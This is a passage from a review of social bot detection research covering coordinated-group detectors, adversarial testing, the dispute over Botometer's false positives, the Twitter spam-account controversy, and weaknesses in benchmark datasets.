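From about 2012, several research teams independently began to look for groups of bots. Operators can make each bot look as human as they like, but the bots still have to do their job, so a thousand accounts that all promote one candidate must at some point do similar things.

An accidental pattern can also expose a group of bots. *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet* (Echeverria, Besel and Zhou, 2017) describes a botnet of more than 350,000 accounts that tweeted random quotations from Star Wars novels. On a map, the tweets' locations filled two rectangles, one over Europe and one over the United States, spread evenly across cities, deserts and open sea. A single tweet from the sea could have come from someone on a ship, so the pattern was visible only in the tweets as a whole. The accounts had also been created in batches and tweeted only in their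 first few minutes. The researchers searched for the same habit and found a second botnet of more than 500,000 accounts, which had carried out a large spam attack in 2012. The bots lacked many of the features that people building detectors at the time assumed all bots shared.

Simple statistics can also reveal batches of fake accounts. Viswanath and colleagues compare the accounts behind an activity, such as retweeting a post, with a normal crowd. If their joining dates or follower counts are distributed very differently, somebody has probably tampered with the activity. Cresci and colleagues tried this method in their 2017 spambot study and found that the newer bots had abnormal distributions of both. Because the method shows that a crowd contains fakes without identifying them, a platform could use it to discount a suspicious retweet count but not to suspend accounts.

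### Digital DNA

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2016), in *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*, proposed a method that does pick out individual accounts. It writes each account's history as a string of letters, one per action, and looks for long strings that many accounts have in common. In the version from *Social Fingerprinting*, A stands for an ordinary tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. Here are five invented accounts with ten actions each:

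| Account | Actions, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | C**TATTATA**AC |
| 2 | AA**TATTATA**C |
| 3 | **TATTATA**CCT |
| 4 | ACCACTCCAA |
| 5 | CCTCAAACTT |

The algorithm looks for the longest common substring, meaning an unbroken run of letters. WASHINGTON and RINGTONE, for example, share INGTON. It finds the longest run that at least two accounts share, then the longest that at least three share, and so on:

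| Accounts sharing the run | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest run | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Accounts 2 and 3 share the eight letters TATTATAC, and account 1 shares the first seven of them. No run longer than two letters occurs in four accounts. If *L*(*k*) is the length of the longest run that *k* accounts share, the algorithm computes

*L*(*k*) − *L*(*k* − 1)

for each *k* from 3 upwards, which here gives −1, −5 and 0. The steepest drop comes between three accounts and four, so it labels the three accounts that share the seven-letter run as bots. It needs no labelled examples, because it takes the threshold from the shape of the curve.

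Real strings had up to 3,200 letters, one for each tweet that Twitter let researchers download. Among the Rome candidate's bots, 400 accounts shared a run of 774 actions. Among people, the longest shared run shrank quickly as more accounts were compared.

In a half-and-half mixture of people and the candidate's bots, the method found 97% of the bots and wrongly flagged about 2% of the people. In a second mixture, with the Amazon advertisers, it found 86% of the bots and wrongly flagged no one. An older clustering method also compared accounts with each other, but it relied mostly on the text of tweets and did little better than chance on the first mixture and slightly worse than chance on the second. The choice of letters also mattered. When Cresci and colleagues used them to encode what each tweet contained, such as links or hashtags, the Amazon bots no longer stood out clearly from people.

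These results should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers had labelled the bots by looking for accounts that behaved alike, which is also how the method detects them. The test would have left out any bot that behaved unlike the others. The human accounts belonged to random users, who had no particular reason to act together. A harder test would have compared the bots with the other half of the candidate's retweeters, whom the annotators had not labelled as bots and many of whom were presumably supporters.

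Cresci and colleagues also tested mixtures of 5,000 accounts in which 1% to 10% were bots, and the method performed worse when bots were rarer. If the error rates from the first mixture held when 1% of accounts were bots, only about a third of the flagged accounts would be bots. The researchers mainly envisaged using the method on a preselected group, such as the followers of one account or the users of one hashtag, where bots might be far more common.

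### Synchronised timing

Digital DNA ignores the clock, so two accounts can match even if one acts a week after the other. DeBot, a system from the University of New Mexico, relies on the clock instead. Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen (2017), in *On-Demand Bot Detection and Archival System*, describe four steps:

1. DeBot collects tweets on trending topics.
2. It uses hashing, a quick way of sorting similar items together, to discard accounts whose activity doesn't closely match anyone else's.
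3. It follows the remaining accounts for several hours.
4. It calculates how strongly their activity is correlated and reports the highly correlated accounts as bots.

The correlation has to allow for small delays. If one account posts at 12:00:05 and 12:07:41 and another at 12:00:08 and 12:07:43, a second-by-second comparison shows no match. DeBot uses dynamic time warping, which slightly stretches or compresses two timelines to find the best alignment before comparing them.

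On a large platform, a single match is weak evidence that two accounts are linked. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1% chance of posting at nearly the same moment on any one occasion. 300 million accounts form about 45 quadrillion pairs, so about 45 billion pairs would match on three occasions out of three by chance. The expected number of pairs matching on ten out of ten is about 0.0005. *Discovery and classification of Twitter bots* (2020) describes a system that requires repeated matches. It counts two tweets as copies if they share most of their words and appear at nearly the same time, and it links two accounts only after this has happened with several tweets in several different periods.

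By February 2017, DeBot had collected more than 710,000 bots in a year and a half. Chavoshi and colleagues report that its false-positive rate is almost zero, but their evidence is partly indirect. Twitter suspended about 45% of a sample within 12 weeks, and BotOrNot flagged 59%. Of the tweets that DeBot had matched by time, 78% also matched in text or original author. These results suggest that the accounts were connected, but don't directly show that software ran them. The 41% that BotOrNot didn't flag could be bots it missed or accounts that DeBot misidentified as bots.

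### Dense blocks in a network

Another family of methods analyzes who follows or retweets whom. One can write a follower network as a grid, called an adjacency matrix, with a row for each follower and a column for each account they might follow. A cell contains 1 if the row's account follows the column's account, and 0 otherwise. Nearly all cells contain 0. For example, if 100 million accounts each follow 200 others, 0.0002% of the cells contain 1.

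Suppose a seller has 1,000 fake followers and 50 customers, and makes every fake follow every customer. With these rows and columns placed side by side, the grid contains a block of 50,000 cells that are all 1. Detection algorithms search for such blocks without knowing in advance which rows and columns belong together. The seller could avoid a full block by having each fake follow fewer customers, but would then need more fakes to deliver the same number of followers.

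The fake followers in a block don't need to follow each other. Wang and colleagues note that earlier measurements had found that fake accounts worked their way into existing communities rather than forming their own clusters. A method that looks for links between fakes would miss these accounts, but one that looks for shared targets might still find them.

### From bots to coordinated behaviour

Among the 236 detectors classified in the review, new ones that analysed groups of accounts first outnumbered new ones that analysed single accounts in 2018. This count measures researchers' interest, not how well the methods worked or whether platforms used them. Cresci (2019), in *Detecting Malicious Social Bots*, called the group methods the state of the art. Supervised detectors, which learn from labelled accounts, also kept increasing in number. Every detector in the review that relied on the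 text of posts was still supervised and judged accounts one at a time.

Platforms changed their emphasis at about the same time. In 2018, Facebook and Twitter acknowledged the importance of "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", meaning groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. This category doesn't depend on automation, so it includes the Internet Research Agency's paid human bloggers and leaves out the automated account @big_ben_clock. The review predicts that bots, cyborgs and human trolls will become impossible to tell apart, and recommends the change partly for that reason.

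But people coordinate for honest reasons too. Members of a fan club may retweet everything a singer posts within minutes, and activists may agree to post the same slogan at noon. The calculation about chance matches doesn't keep them from being flagged, because it assumes that accounts act independently, which these don't. One method described in *Social Fingerprinting* treats a group as suspicious only if it repeats a collective action in response to the same kind of event, since a single instance may be innocent. That would clear people who all reacted to one piece of news, but probably not the fan club. According to the review, nobody had yet proposed and tested an automatic way to separate authentic from inauthentic coordination. Somebody therefore still has to find out why the accounts that a group detector lists act together.

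Computation is another problem, because comparing every pair of accounts takes about four times as much work when the number of accounts doubles. DeBot avoids most of the comparisons by hashing, and digital DNA avoids them with an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of accounts. Both still need a record of what each account did, which outside researchers could collect only slowly under Twitter's download limits. A platform doesn't face those limits on its own data, but the review still described detecting coordination at scale as a largely open problem.

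Group methods also cannot detect a bot that acts alone. DeBot needs at least two accounts as input, and the review acknowledges that a sophisticated single bot leaves fewer traces than a botnet. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, because an agent that books one flight for one customer is not coordinating with other agents. Thousands of agents from the same company might behave alike, and a website might even detect them all changing after the same software update. But they would be alike because they were the same product, while each was working for a different customer. Similar behaviour among agents is therefore not evidence of a common operator with a common purpose, as it is in a botnet.

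### Testing detectors on bots that do not exist yet

Researchers designed group detectors after seeing bots that earlier methods missed, so these detectors were as reactive as the ones before them. Some researchers therefore proposed attacking their own detectors first. This approach comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of how models fail under deliberate attack. Researchers can test a detector with existing bots that evade detection, bots they build for the purpose, or simulated bots. The DARPA challenge had already used purpose-built bots, but to compare detectors rather than to anticipate future bots.

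*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019) simulated the evolution of bots. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the most successful, to produce artificial descendants of known bots. These descendants escaped the detection techniques of the time, and the researchers learned from them where those techniques needed improvement. The method resembles the earlier example of operators copying their surviving bots, but in a simulation the detector's designers can see the results before any operator does.

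Cresci and Petrocchi (2021), in *The coming age of adversarial social bot detection*, urged other researchers to take up the approach and suggested automating it with a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one model learns to produce convincing fakes while another learns to recognise them, and competing improves both. In 2020, nobody had used the complete scheme to train a bot detector, but one team had trained better detectors by using such a network to generate extra bots for the training data. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, used an adversarial method to build a dataset of messages in which language models impersonate real users.

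The main difficulty is knowing whether simulated bots resemble the ones operators will build. A genetic algorithm only varies the bots and behaviours its designers chose to represent. It could have made the Rome retweeters harder to detect, but it would not have produced a botnet that tweets quotes from Star Wars novels, tagged with locations in the middle of the ocean. A detector that withstands simulated bots has passed a harder test than one that only recognises old bots, but its recall on the next real botnet cannot be measured until someone finds that botnet.

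## 2018 to 2022: people labelled as bots, and the dispute over how many bots there are

Most social scientists who needed a bot detector in these years used Botometer rather than the group methods. It had a website, an interface for scoring accounts in bulk, and a series of published papers supporting it. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reported that a Google Scholar search for its old and new names returned 918 results in July 2020, nearly half of them from 2019 or later.

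Several prominent counts of bots came from Botometer. The Pew Research Center concluded in 2018 that automated accounts had posted two-thirds of the tweets linking to popular websites. Bessi and Ferrara attributed 19% of the tweets about the 2016 US presidential election to social bots. Keller and Klinger reported that bots made up 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German parties during the 2017 election campaign. All three figures include any people whom Botometer mistook for bots. Two pairs of researchers tried to find out how many people were misclassified in this way.

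### Testing Botometer on obvious cases

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser chose mostly obvious cases because a detector ought to do well on those. They took 516 members of the German parliament, 502 members of the US Congress, 928 bots, most of which identified themselves as bots, and 27 German-language bots. They added 2,161 accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled. A script requested a score for each of the 4,134 accounts every midnight from March to June 2019.

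Botometer had an overall AUC of 0.85, but it distinguished the 928 bots from the US politicians much better (AUC 0.93) than from the German politicians (AUC 0.77). The bots were the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes entirely from Botometer giving the Germans higher bot scores.

At a threshold of 0.76 and with bots making up 15% of accounts, Botometer had a precision of 59% and a recall of 20% on the full set. With only the German politicians and the 928 bots, precision fell to 24% and recall to 10%. About three in four flagged accounts then belonged to members of parliament, and Botometer missed nine in ten bots. These figures imply that it flagged between 5% and 6% of the politicians, so a bot was less than twice as likely as a politician to be flagged.

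Botometer's developers suggested that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who scored above the threshold. One had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter automatically. Most of the others had not been tweeting, which suggests that inactivity caused many of the errors.

Scores also changed from day to day. The table gives the share of each group that scored both above and below 0.76 at some point in the three months.

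| Group | Accounts | Crossed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US politicians | 502 | 0.6% |
| People labelled by Botometer's developers | 1,462 | 3.1% |
| German politicians | 516 | 7.4% |
| Bots labelled by Botometer's developers | 699 | 13.9% |
| German-language bots | 27 | 22.2% |
| New bots | 928 | 27.2% |

Two researchers who scored the new bots on different days could therefore get different lists. A platform that scored accounts every day and acted on the first score above 0.76 would accumulate false positives. Within three months, it would have acted against at least 7.4% of the German politicians.

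The low recall may not reflect how well Botometer works in general. Many of the 928 bots came from Botwiki, a catalogue of creative and entertaining bots, and a detector trained largely on spammers might miss them and still catch spam. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser don't consider Botometer a bad tool, and they note that a version released in 2020 performed better. They recommend using Botometer as one step in an investigation, with people checking the accounts it flags.

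### Checking the accounts that published studies had counted

Gallwitz and Kreil also began with accounts known to belong to people. In April 2018 Botometer gave 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5, the threshold researchers used most often. In May 2019 it did so for only 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had meanwhile added these accounts to the training data as examples of people. If they are right, the AUC of 0.93 for US politicians, which dates from the same spring, partly measured Botometer's performance on accounts it had been trained on.

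Botometer flagged larger shares of other groups in May 2019: 10.5% of NASA-related accounts, 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of dpa, the German news agency. In their reply, *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci and colleagues object that social media teams often run the accounts of public figures, so these accounts don't represent ordinary users. This is a fair objection to quoting the 47% as a general error rate. But Gallwitz and Kreil make much the same point about hand-picked lists, so they then examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in real studies.

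The first was Keller and Klinger's study of party followers, which put the share of bots at 9.9%, or about 83,000 accounts. Asked for examples, Keller supplied four accounts. According to Gallwitz and Kreil's *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* (2019), all four belonged to German businesses, had nothing to do with politics and didn't appear automated. Gallwitz and Kreil then repeated the study in May 2019 with the same seven parties and the same threshold of 0.76. Of the 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once, Botometer flagged 270,572, or 51.8%. A change in how Botometer scored accounts seems a likelier explanation than a real fivefold rise in the share of bots within 20 months.

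Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th and examined these 109 by hand. They looked at when each account tweeted, which apps it had used and how it talked to other users, and judged none to be a bot. More than a fifth had posted a single tweet, and they found that any new account with one tweet scored close to the maximum. One of these belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got an answer. Other accounts had been inactive for months or years, and six users had let a mobile game tweet for them.

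From this they conclude that the best guess for the number of social bots among the followers is zero. The sample supports a weaker claim, because finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or some 7,300, being bots. They also didn't check the accounts that Botometer had not flagged, and assumed only that it did no worse than chance. That assumption is doubtful because Botometer gave very high scores to dormant accounts, and an active bot with a convincing profile could well have scored lower.

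The second check avoids most of the problem with dormant accounts, because every account in it had tweeted something containing a vaccine-related keyword. Dunn and colleagues had used Botometer to study who spread criticism of vaccines, and gave Gallwitz and Kreil their list of "bots", the 197,971 accounts out of 5.1 million that Botometer had flagged at a threshold of 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132, of which 11 no longer existed. Of the remaining 121, 116 showed no sign of automation, including a trauma surgery specialist and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five, including a Dutch feed of research jobs, used some automation, but none of them spread anything against vaccines.

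Precision in this sample was therefore about 4%, or 12% if all 11 missing accounts were bots. Botometer wrongly flagged only about 3.7% of the accounts in the study, a far lower rate than for Reuters journalists, but bots were so rare among these accounts that nearly every flag was wrong.

Two other teams checked Botometer's labels by hand and got similar results. One found no bots in a random sample of 500 accounts tweeting about masks, though Botometer had flagged 29 of them. The other, in a study of opinions on vaccines, checked 68 flagged accounts and found that only one was automated. That account shared articles from a personal blog.

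### Is counting bots with a threshold circular?

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that the usual way of counting bots would be unsound even with a better detector. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Botometer produces a score, and the researcher decides how high a score makes an account a bot.
2. The choice of threshold determines the count. Among the German party followers, a threshold of 0.76 gives 51.8% bots and one of 0.5 gives 67%. Other thresholds could give almost any figure.
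3. The threshold that produces the fewest errors depends on how common bots are.
4. How common bots are is what the researcher wants to find out.
5. The researcher must therefore assume an answer in order to measure it.

The third step follows from Bayes' rule. To make as few mistakes as possible, a classifier should label an account with features *x* a bot only if

*p*(bot) × *p*(*x* | bot) > (1 − *p*(bot)) × *p*(*x* | human).

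Here *p*(bot) is the base rate, and *p*(*x* | bot) is the probability that a bot has these features. Suppose an account's features are ten times as common among bots as among people. If 15% of accounts are bots, the left side is larger (0.15 × 10 = 1.5, against 0.85) and the account counts as a bot. If 5% are bots, the right side is larger (0.5 against 0.95) and the same account counts as a person. The base rate matters because Botometer's scores for bots and people overlap heavily. It would hardly matter if the two groups had almost no features in common.

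Botometer's own probability score relies on circular reasoning. It assumes that 15% of accounts are bots, an estimate from an earlier version of Botometer, and nobody checked the accounts that version had counted.

The first four steps hold, but the conclusion is too strong. A researcher needs the base rate to choose the best threshold for judging individual accounts. Counting doesn't require the best threshold, as long as the researcher knows how often the detector errs at the one in use. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of accounts that the detector flags is

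*q* = *r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*),

which gives

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

No guess about the base rate enters this formula. It works at any threshold where the detector flags bots and people at different rates.

But the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, *f*. If a detector with a recall of 80% flags 12% of accounts, a false-positive rate of 10% implies that about 2.9% of accounts are bots, 11% implies 1.4%, and 12% implies none. Botometer's false-positive rate ranged from 0.4% to 35.9% between groups in the same month, so researchers can't assume that a rate measured in one population holds in another. They have to measure it by hand-checking a sample of the accounts under study, including some that the detector did not flag.

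So the objection invalidates bot counts that nobody has checked by hand, and most of the studies Gallwitz and Kreil had in mind relied on such counts. It doesn't justify their further claim that there is little hope of Botometer helping to estimate how common bots are. When people check a sample by hand, the detector can still direct them to the accounts most likely to be bots, which saves a lot of reading when bots are rare.

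### The reply from bot researchers

Cresci and colleagues, who published the latest version of their reply in July 2025, have a stake in the dispute. Two of the six, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped develop Botometer, and Cresci led much of the work on group detection.

Cresci and colleagues argue that a critic should test a detector against the definition its makers used. Botometer is meant to detect accounts run at least partly by software, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil looked for accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. Cresci and colleagues also accuse the pair of changing their criteria within the paper, for example by treating accounts that automatically post news headlines as human, and by sometimes ignoring suspended accounts and sometimes counting them as human.

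The complaint about consistency seems justified, since a news agency's account that posts headlines automatically is a bot by Botometer's definition. But counting such accounts as bots changes the results very little, because the great majority of the flagged accounts were false positives under either definition. Under the broad definition, the vaccine sample contains five bots in 121 instead of none. Among the 109 party followers, the cross-posters and game players might add a few more. Only one of the 27 flagged politicians had automated anything.

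The objection that one tool can't represent a whole field is stronger. Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that social bot research is "fundamentally flawed", but they tested only Botometer, a supervised detector that judges accounts one at a time. Their results don't apply to digital DNA or DeBot, which work differently and have their own weaknesses. Cresci and colleagues add that platforms have removed malicious accounts as a result of bot research, and that platforms' own removals have sometimes confirmed researchers' findings. But much of what the public heard about bots came from Botometer, and the problem was serious for social scientists who relied on it, even if computer scientists had better methods.

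Gallwitz and Kreil also write that they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. The Rome candidate's automated retweeters, with their stolen photographs, seem to be examples. The pair's samples show that Botometer mostly flagged people, but not whether malicious social bots exist.

The two sides disagree less about what researchers should do than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues advise anyone using a detector to check some of its labels by hand, repeat the analysis at several thresholds and publish the accounts and their scores. They also accept that detectors can give different answers at different times. Gallwitz and Kreil go further and would ignore any claim about how common or influential bots are if it comes without a list of account IDs.

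### Opinions as evidence of automation

Checking by hand relies on people being able to recognise a bot, but their judgement partly depends on whether they agree with the account. Gallwitz and Kreil cite *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!* (2021), a study by Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues, as evidence that people treat opposing political views as a sign of automation. The same bias can also help real bots escape notice. *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Bots and Online Political Communication* (2024) cites research in which users engaged more with human-like bots that shared their party allegiance, and were less likely to examine an account that shared their stance.

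This is a problem for training data as well as for arguments on Twitter. If labellers mistook, say, 5% of the people on their own side of a debate for bots, and 15% of those on the other side, a classifier trained on their labels could learn to treat the other side's slogans as a sign of a bot. Its output would then seem to show that the other side relied on bots. Two labellers who shared the bias would agree with each other, so a high kappa would not rule it out.

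Users' accusations that others are bots would be an even riskier source of labels. *You are a Bot!* (2023) examines such accusations on Twitter going back to 2007 and warns against using them uncritically to train or test detectors. It also calls for research on what happens to people whose opinions others dismiss as "bot chatter".

Gallwitz and Kreil point out that labellers who have read that bots are everywhere will expect to find many and will accept weaker evidence for each. The circularity they found in thresholds therefore applies to human judgement too. Their own expectations could have biased their checks in the opposite direction, since they had argued publicly in 2019 that there was no evidence that social bots exist. Cresci and colleagues criticise them for not publishing their labelling rules, but Gallwitz and Kreil did publish a list of the accounts with a comment on each, so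 others can examine their judgements.

### The sale of Twitter

In April 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. Twitter had told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its monetisable daily active users, the accounts that logged in on a given day and could be shown advertising. It had 229 million such users in the first quarter of 2022. The estimate came from an internal review of a sample of accounts, according to the annual report quoted in Techdirt's *If Someone Is Prattling On About Spam On Twitter* (2022).

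On 13 May Musk tweeted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" while he waited for proof of the figure. Three days later Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief executive, responded in a thread, saying that the estimate rested on "multiple human reviews" and that nobody outside the company could reproduce it, because the reviewers needed private data that Twitter couldn't share (Fortune, 2022). Outsiders could not even tell which accounts counted as monetisable users on a given day. Musk replied with a poop emoji and then asked, according to Silicon Republic, "So how do advertisers know what they're getting for their money?"

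The next day Musk said that more than 20% of accounts were fake. In July he announced that he was ending the agreement, and Twitter sued to enforce it. According to *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024), Musk's lawyers used Botometer to claim that 33% of "visible accounts" were "false or spam". Musk went ahead with the purchase in October, shortly before the trial was due to start.

The figures of 5% and 33% sound contradictory, but they could both be true, because they describe different populations. Many people log in to Twitter only to read, and an outsider collecting tweets never sees them. If 5% of daily users were spam accounts, and all of these tweeted while only 15% of daily users tweeted at all, then a third of the visible accounts would be spam. (These proportions are invented, but the effect is real whenever spam accounts tweet more often than other users do.)

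The two sides were also counting different things, because Botometer looks for automation, while Twitter's estimate covered false or spam accounts.

Varol (2022), in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter’s bot problem?*, shows how much the estimated share of bots depends on how researchers count accounts, even with one detector and one dataset. Varol, who had led the 2017 study that produced the estimate of 9–15%, applied a lightweight version of Botometer to an archive of public tweets. Among accounts that still existed in 2022, 8.6% appeared to be bots. But 11.3% of the accounts in the archive disappeared within a year, and some were probably bots that Twitter removed. Counting all of them as bots raised the figure to about 20%. Scoring every account on its profile at the time it tweeted gave 16.5%.

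Varol considers the earlier estimate of 9–15% still reasonable given these results. But the agreement is weak evidence, because both studies used versions of the same detector and would tend to share its errors.

An estimate based on human review was much lower. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had its moderators examine two samples of 250 accounts. *How would you measure the prevalence of Spam/Fake accounts on Twitter?* reports that they found six spam-like accounts among recent followers of Twitter's own account and five among users who had tweeted in a particular hour. With samples of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The results seem to favour Twitter's figure over Musk's, but neither sample was drawn at random from daily users, and a careful spammer could have fooled the moderators.

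Twitter could have drawn a random sample, so sampling error need not have been a serious problem. With 2,000 accounts, an estimate of 5% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. The uncertainty was in how reviewers decided that an account was false, and Twitter disclosed little about that. When the US financial regulator asked for the method, Twitter (2022) answered that it had reviewed a sample internally and applied its "business judgment".

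Musk's figure was no easier to check, because an outsider would have needed the list of accounts, the score above which an account counted as a bot, and Botometer's false-positive rate on those accounts. If 33% was the share of accounts that Botometer flagged, and Botometer caught 80% of bots, the true share of bots would be about 33% with a false-positive rate of 10%, but about 6% with a rate of 30%. Botometer's makers wrote in Nieman Lab (May 2022) that estimating the percentage of bots on Twitter had become very difficult, and that arguing over the accuracy of the estimate might miss the point.

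The courts have not settled the number either. Shareholders who had sold while the price was low sued Musk, and in March 2026 a jury found that his tweets of 13 and 17 May had misled investors (The D&O Diary, *Jury in Rare Securities Suit Trial Finds Musk Misled Twitter Investors*, 2026). In July the judge upheld the verdict on the first tweet but not on the second, which contained the claim of more than 20%. He ruled that the market had not reacted to the second tweet, which does not show whether the percentage was right (Reuters, *US judge rejects Elon Musk’s bid to set aside Twitter fraud verdict*, 2026). In November Musk asked an appeals court to overturn the rest of the verdict, arguing that nothing tied the fall in the share price to any falsehood in his tweet (Reuters, *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict*, 2026).

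In *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty*, Moore (2023) argues that investors, authorities and the public should not have to rely on companies for such figures, and proposes regular independent audits. An auditor with access to Twitter's private records could have drawn a sample from the 229 million daily users and published the rules for labelling it. Twitter and Musk would then have been arguing about the same accounts, though they might still have disagreed about which automated ones to call fake.

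## 2018 to 2023: high benchmark scores that did not carry over

While social scientists checked Botometer's output by hand, computer scientists began to examine the data they used to train and test detectors. Most papers that introduced a detector reported its accuracy on a benchmark, a public dataset of labelled accounts for comparing methods. Researchers usually split such a dataset at random into training and test accounts, so both parts contain bots from the same botnets and people found by the same researchers in the same way. A detector with a high score can recognise other accounts of the kinds it was trained on, but it may still miss a botnet that nobody has found yet.

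### Leaving one botnet out

Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) designed a test for this in *LOBO*. They gathered more than 1.5 million bots in about 20 groups, including the Star Wars botnet, the accounts DeBot had reported, and the spambots and fake followers from Cresci and colleagues' studies. To collect human accounts, they started from one real user and moved outwards through the accounts each user followed, assuming that people seldom follow bots.

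A standard tree-based classifier, trained on a mixture of all the groups, was 97.8% accurate on accounts held back from training. The researchers then left each group out of training in turn and tested the classifier on it. They used 500 bots from each group so that the largest botnets would not dominate. When the training data included every group, average accuracy was 94.3%. When it left out the group being tested, the classifier recognised only 57.5% of that group's bots on average. It still caught 98% of the bursty botnet, but less than 1% of one group of newer spambots from the 2017 study.

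Echeverría and colleagues liken a similar average from another run to random guessing, though they note that this test included no people. The comparison is too harsh, because random guessing would also flag half of all people, while the classifier trained on the full mixture wrongly flagged about 1% of them.

They also measured how quickly the classifier improved as they added bots from the missing group to its training data. The table shows the share of the group's remaining bots that the classifier recognised.

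| Group | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star Wars botnet | 59% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| One group of newer spambots | 1% | 72% | 95% | 98% |
| Chao Yang's spammers | 2% | 11% | 49% | 82% |
| Accounts caught by honeypots | 80% | 80% | 81% | 84% |

Bots from one operator can be so similar that a few examples are enough to identify the rest. The honeypot accounts probably came from many operators, so a few of them revealed little about the others. A detector can therefore learn to recognize a new botnet quickly, but only after someone has found some of its bots by other means.

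Reubold, Escher and colleagues (2022), in *How to Protect the Public Opinion Against New Types of Bots?*, tried to build a detector that would pass this test. They used 33 measures of activity and other users' responses, and left out features such as username length, which might only identify a particular botnet. Their detector outperformed both Botometer and Echeverría and colleagues' classifier on botnets left out of training. But they also switched to neural networks and added the text of tweets, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of features helped.

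### The making of TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22

Most early benchmarks covered one topic or a few kinds of bots. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *TwiBot-20*, tried to represent Twitter more broadly. They started from 40 accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, including those of Nancy Pelosi and Amazon. They then collected the accounts' followers and the accounts they followed, and continued outwards for up to three steps. This produced 229,573 accounts, of which they labelled about 11,800 as follows:

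1. If Twitter had verified an account, they labelled it human.
2. For other accounts, they accepted a label if at least four of five paid annotators agreed on it.
3. If the annotators were more divided, the researchers sent the account a simple question and judged it by the answer.
4. They examined the remaining accounts themselves and discarded any on which they could not agree.

The annotators' guidelines listed signs of a bot such as repeated tweets, unoriginal content and links to advertising. Annotators could easily have labelled a bot that avoided these signs as human, and step 4 removed some of the hardest cases. Feng and colleagues defended the labels by showing that the accounts labelled as bots mostly had traits that earlier papers attributed to bots, such as random-looking names. This is weak support because they had also drawn the annotators' guidelines from earlier papers.

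Feng and colleagues tested eight detectors on TwiBot-20, and seven of them also on cresci-2017, the benchmark made from the accounts in the 2017 study of new spambots. Botometer's accuracy was 96% on cresci-2017 and 56% on TwiBot-20. The best detector on TwiBot-20 reached 82%. They attributed such declines to the evolution of bots. But the two datasets also differ in how researchers found and labelled the accounts, so the comparison can't show how much the bots had changed.

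*TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) expanded the approach to a million accounts, starting from the account of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. These were too many to label by hand, so five experts judged each of 1,000 accounts, and the researchers trained seven models on most of these judgements. They combined the models' output with eight handwritten rules, one of which again used verification, and trained a final model on the result to label the whole dataset.

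The final labels agreed with the experts on 90.5% of the accounts set aside for checking. Only 14% of the million accounts in the dataset are labelled as bots. If the experts found the same share among the accounts they judged, labelling every account human would have done nearly as well, with 86% accuracy. An error rate of 9.5% across the dataset would mean about 95,000 wrong labels, compared with about 140,000 accounts labelled as bots.

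The labelling method may also favour some detectors. Three of the seven models were graph neural networks, which combine an account's features with those of the accounts connected to it. When Feng and colleagues compared 35 detectors, the three most accurate on TwiBot-22 were also graph neural networks, of the same or closely related designs. Part of their advantage could come from reproducing the judgements of similar models. Connections between accounts may also help to reveal bots, and graph networks did well on TwiBot-20 too, where people supplied the labels.

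### One question, 98% accuracy

Researchers at MIT found a more basic problem by accident. They wanted to separate bots from people for a study of harmful information, so they downloaded a public dataset and ran an off-the-shelf model, which was 99% accurate. "We assumed we'd done something wrong," one of them, Zachary Schutzman, said in Walsh's *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems*. They got similar results on a second dataset.

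In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), Hays, Schutzman and colleagues tested how simple a detector could be and still score well. They trained decision trees limited to four yes-or-no questions about an account, and compared them with the best published detector for each benchmark. They also trained random forests on all the benchmarks but one and tested them on the one left out. The last column gives these last results.

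| Benchmark | Questions per account (at most) | Accuracy of the tree | Points below the best detector | Accuracy of a forest trained on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 (spambots and fake followers) | 1 | 98% | 2 | 83% |
| midterm-2018 (tweets about US elections) | 1 | 97% | 1 | 77% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 5 | 52% |
| caverlee-2011 (honeypot accounts) | 2 | 91% | 8 | 56% |
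| cresci-2015 (fake followers) | 3 | 98% | 1 | 87% |
| gilani-2017 (sample of Twitter's live stream) | 3 | 77% | 9 | 58% |
| rtbust-2019 (retweeters of Italian tweets) | 4 | 71% | 22 | 52% |

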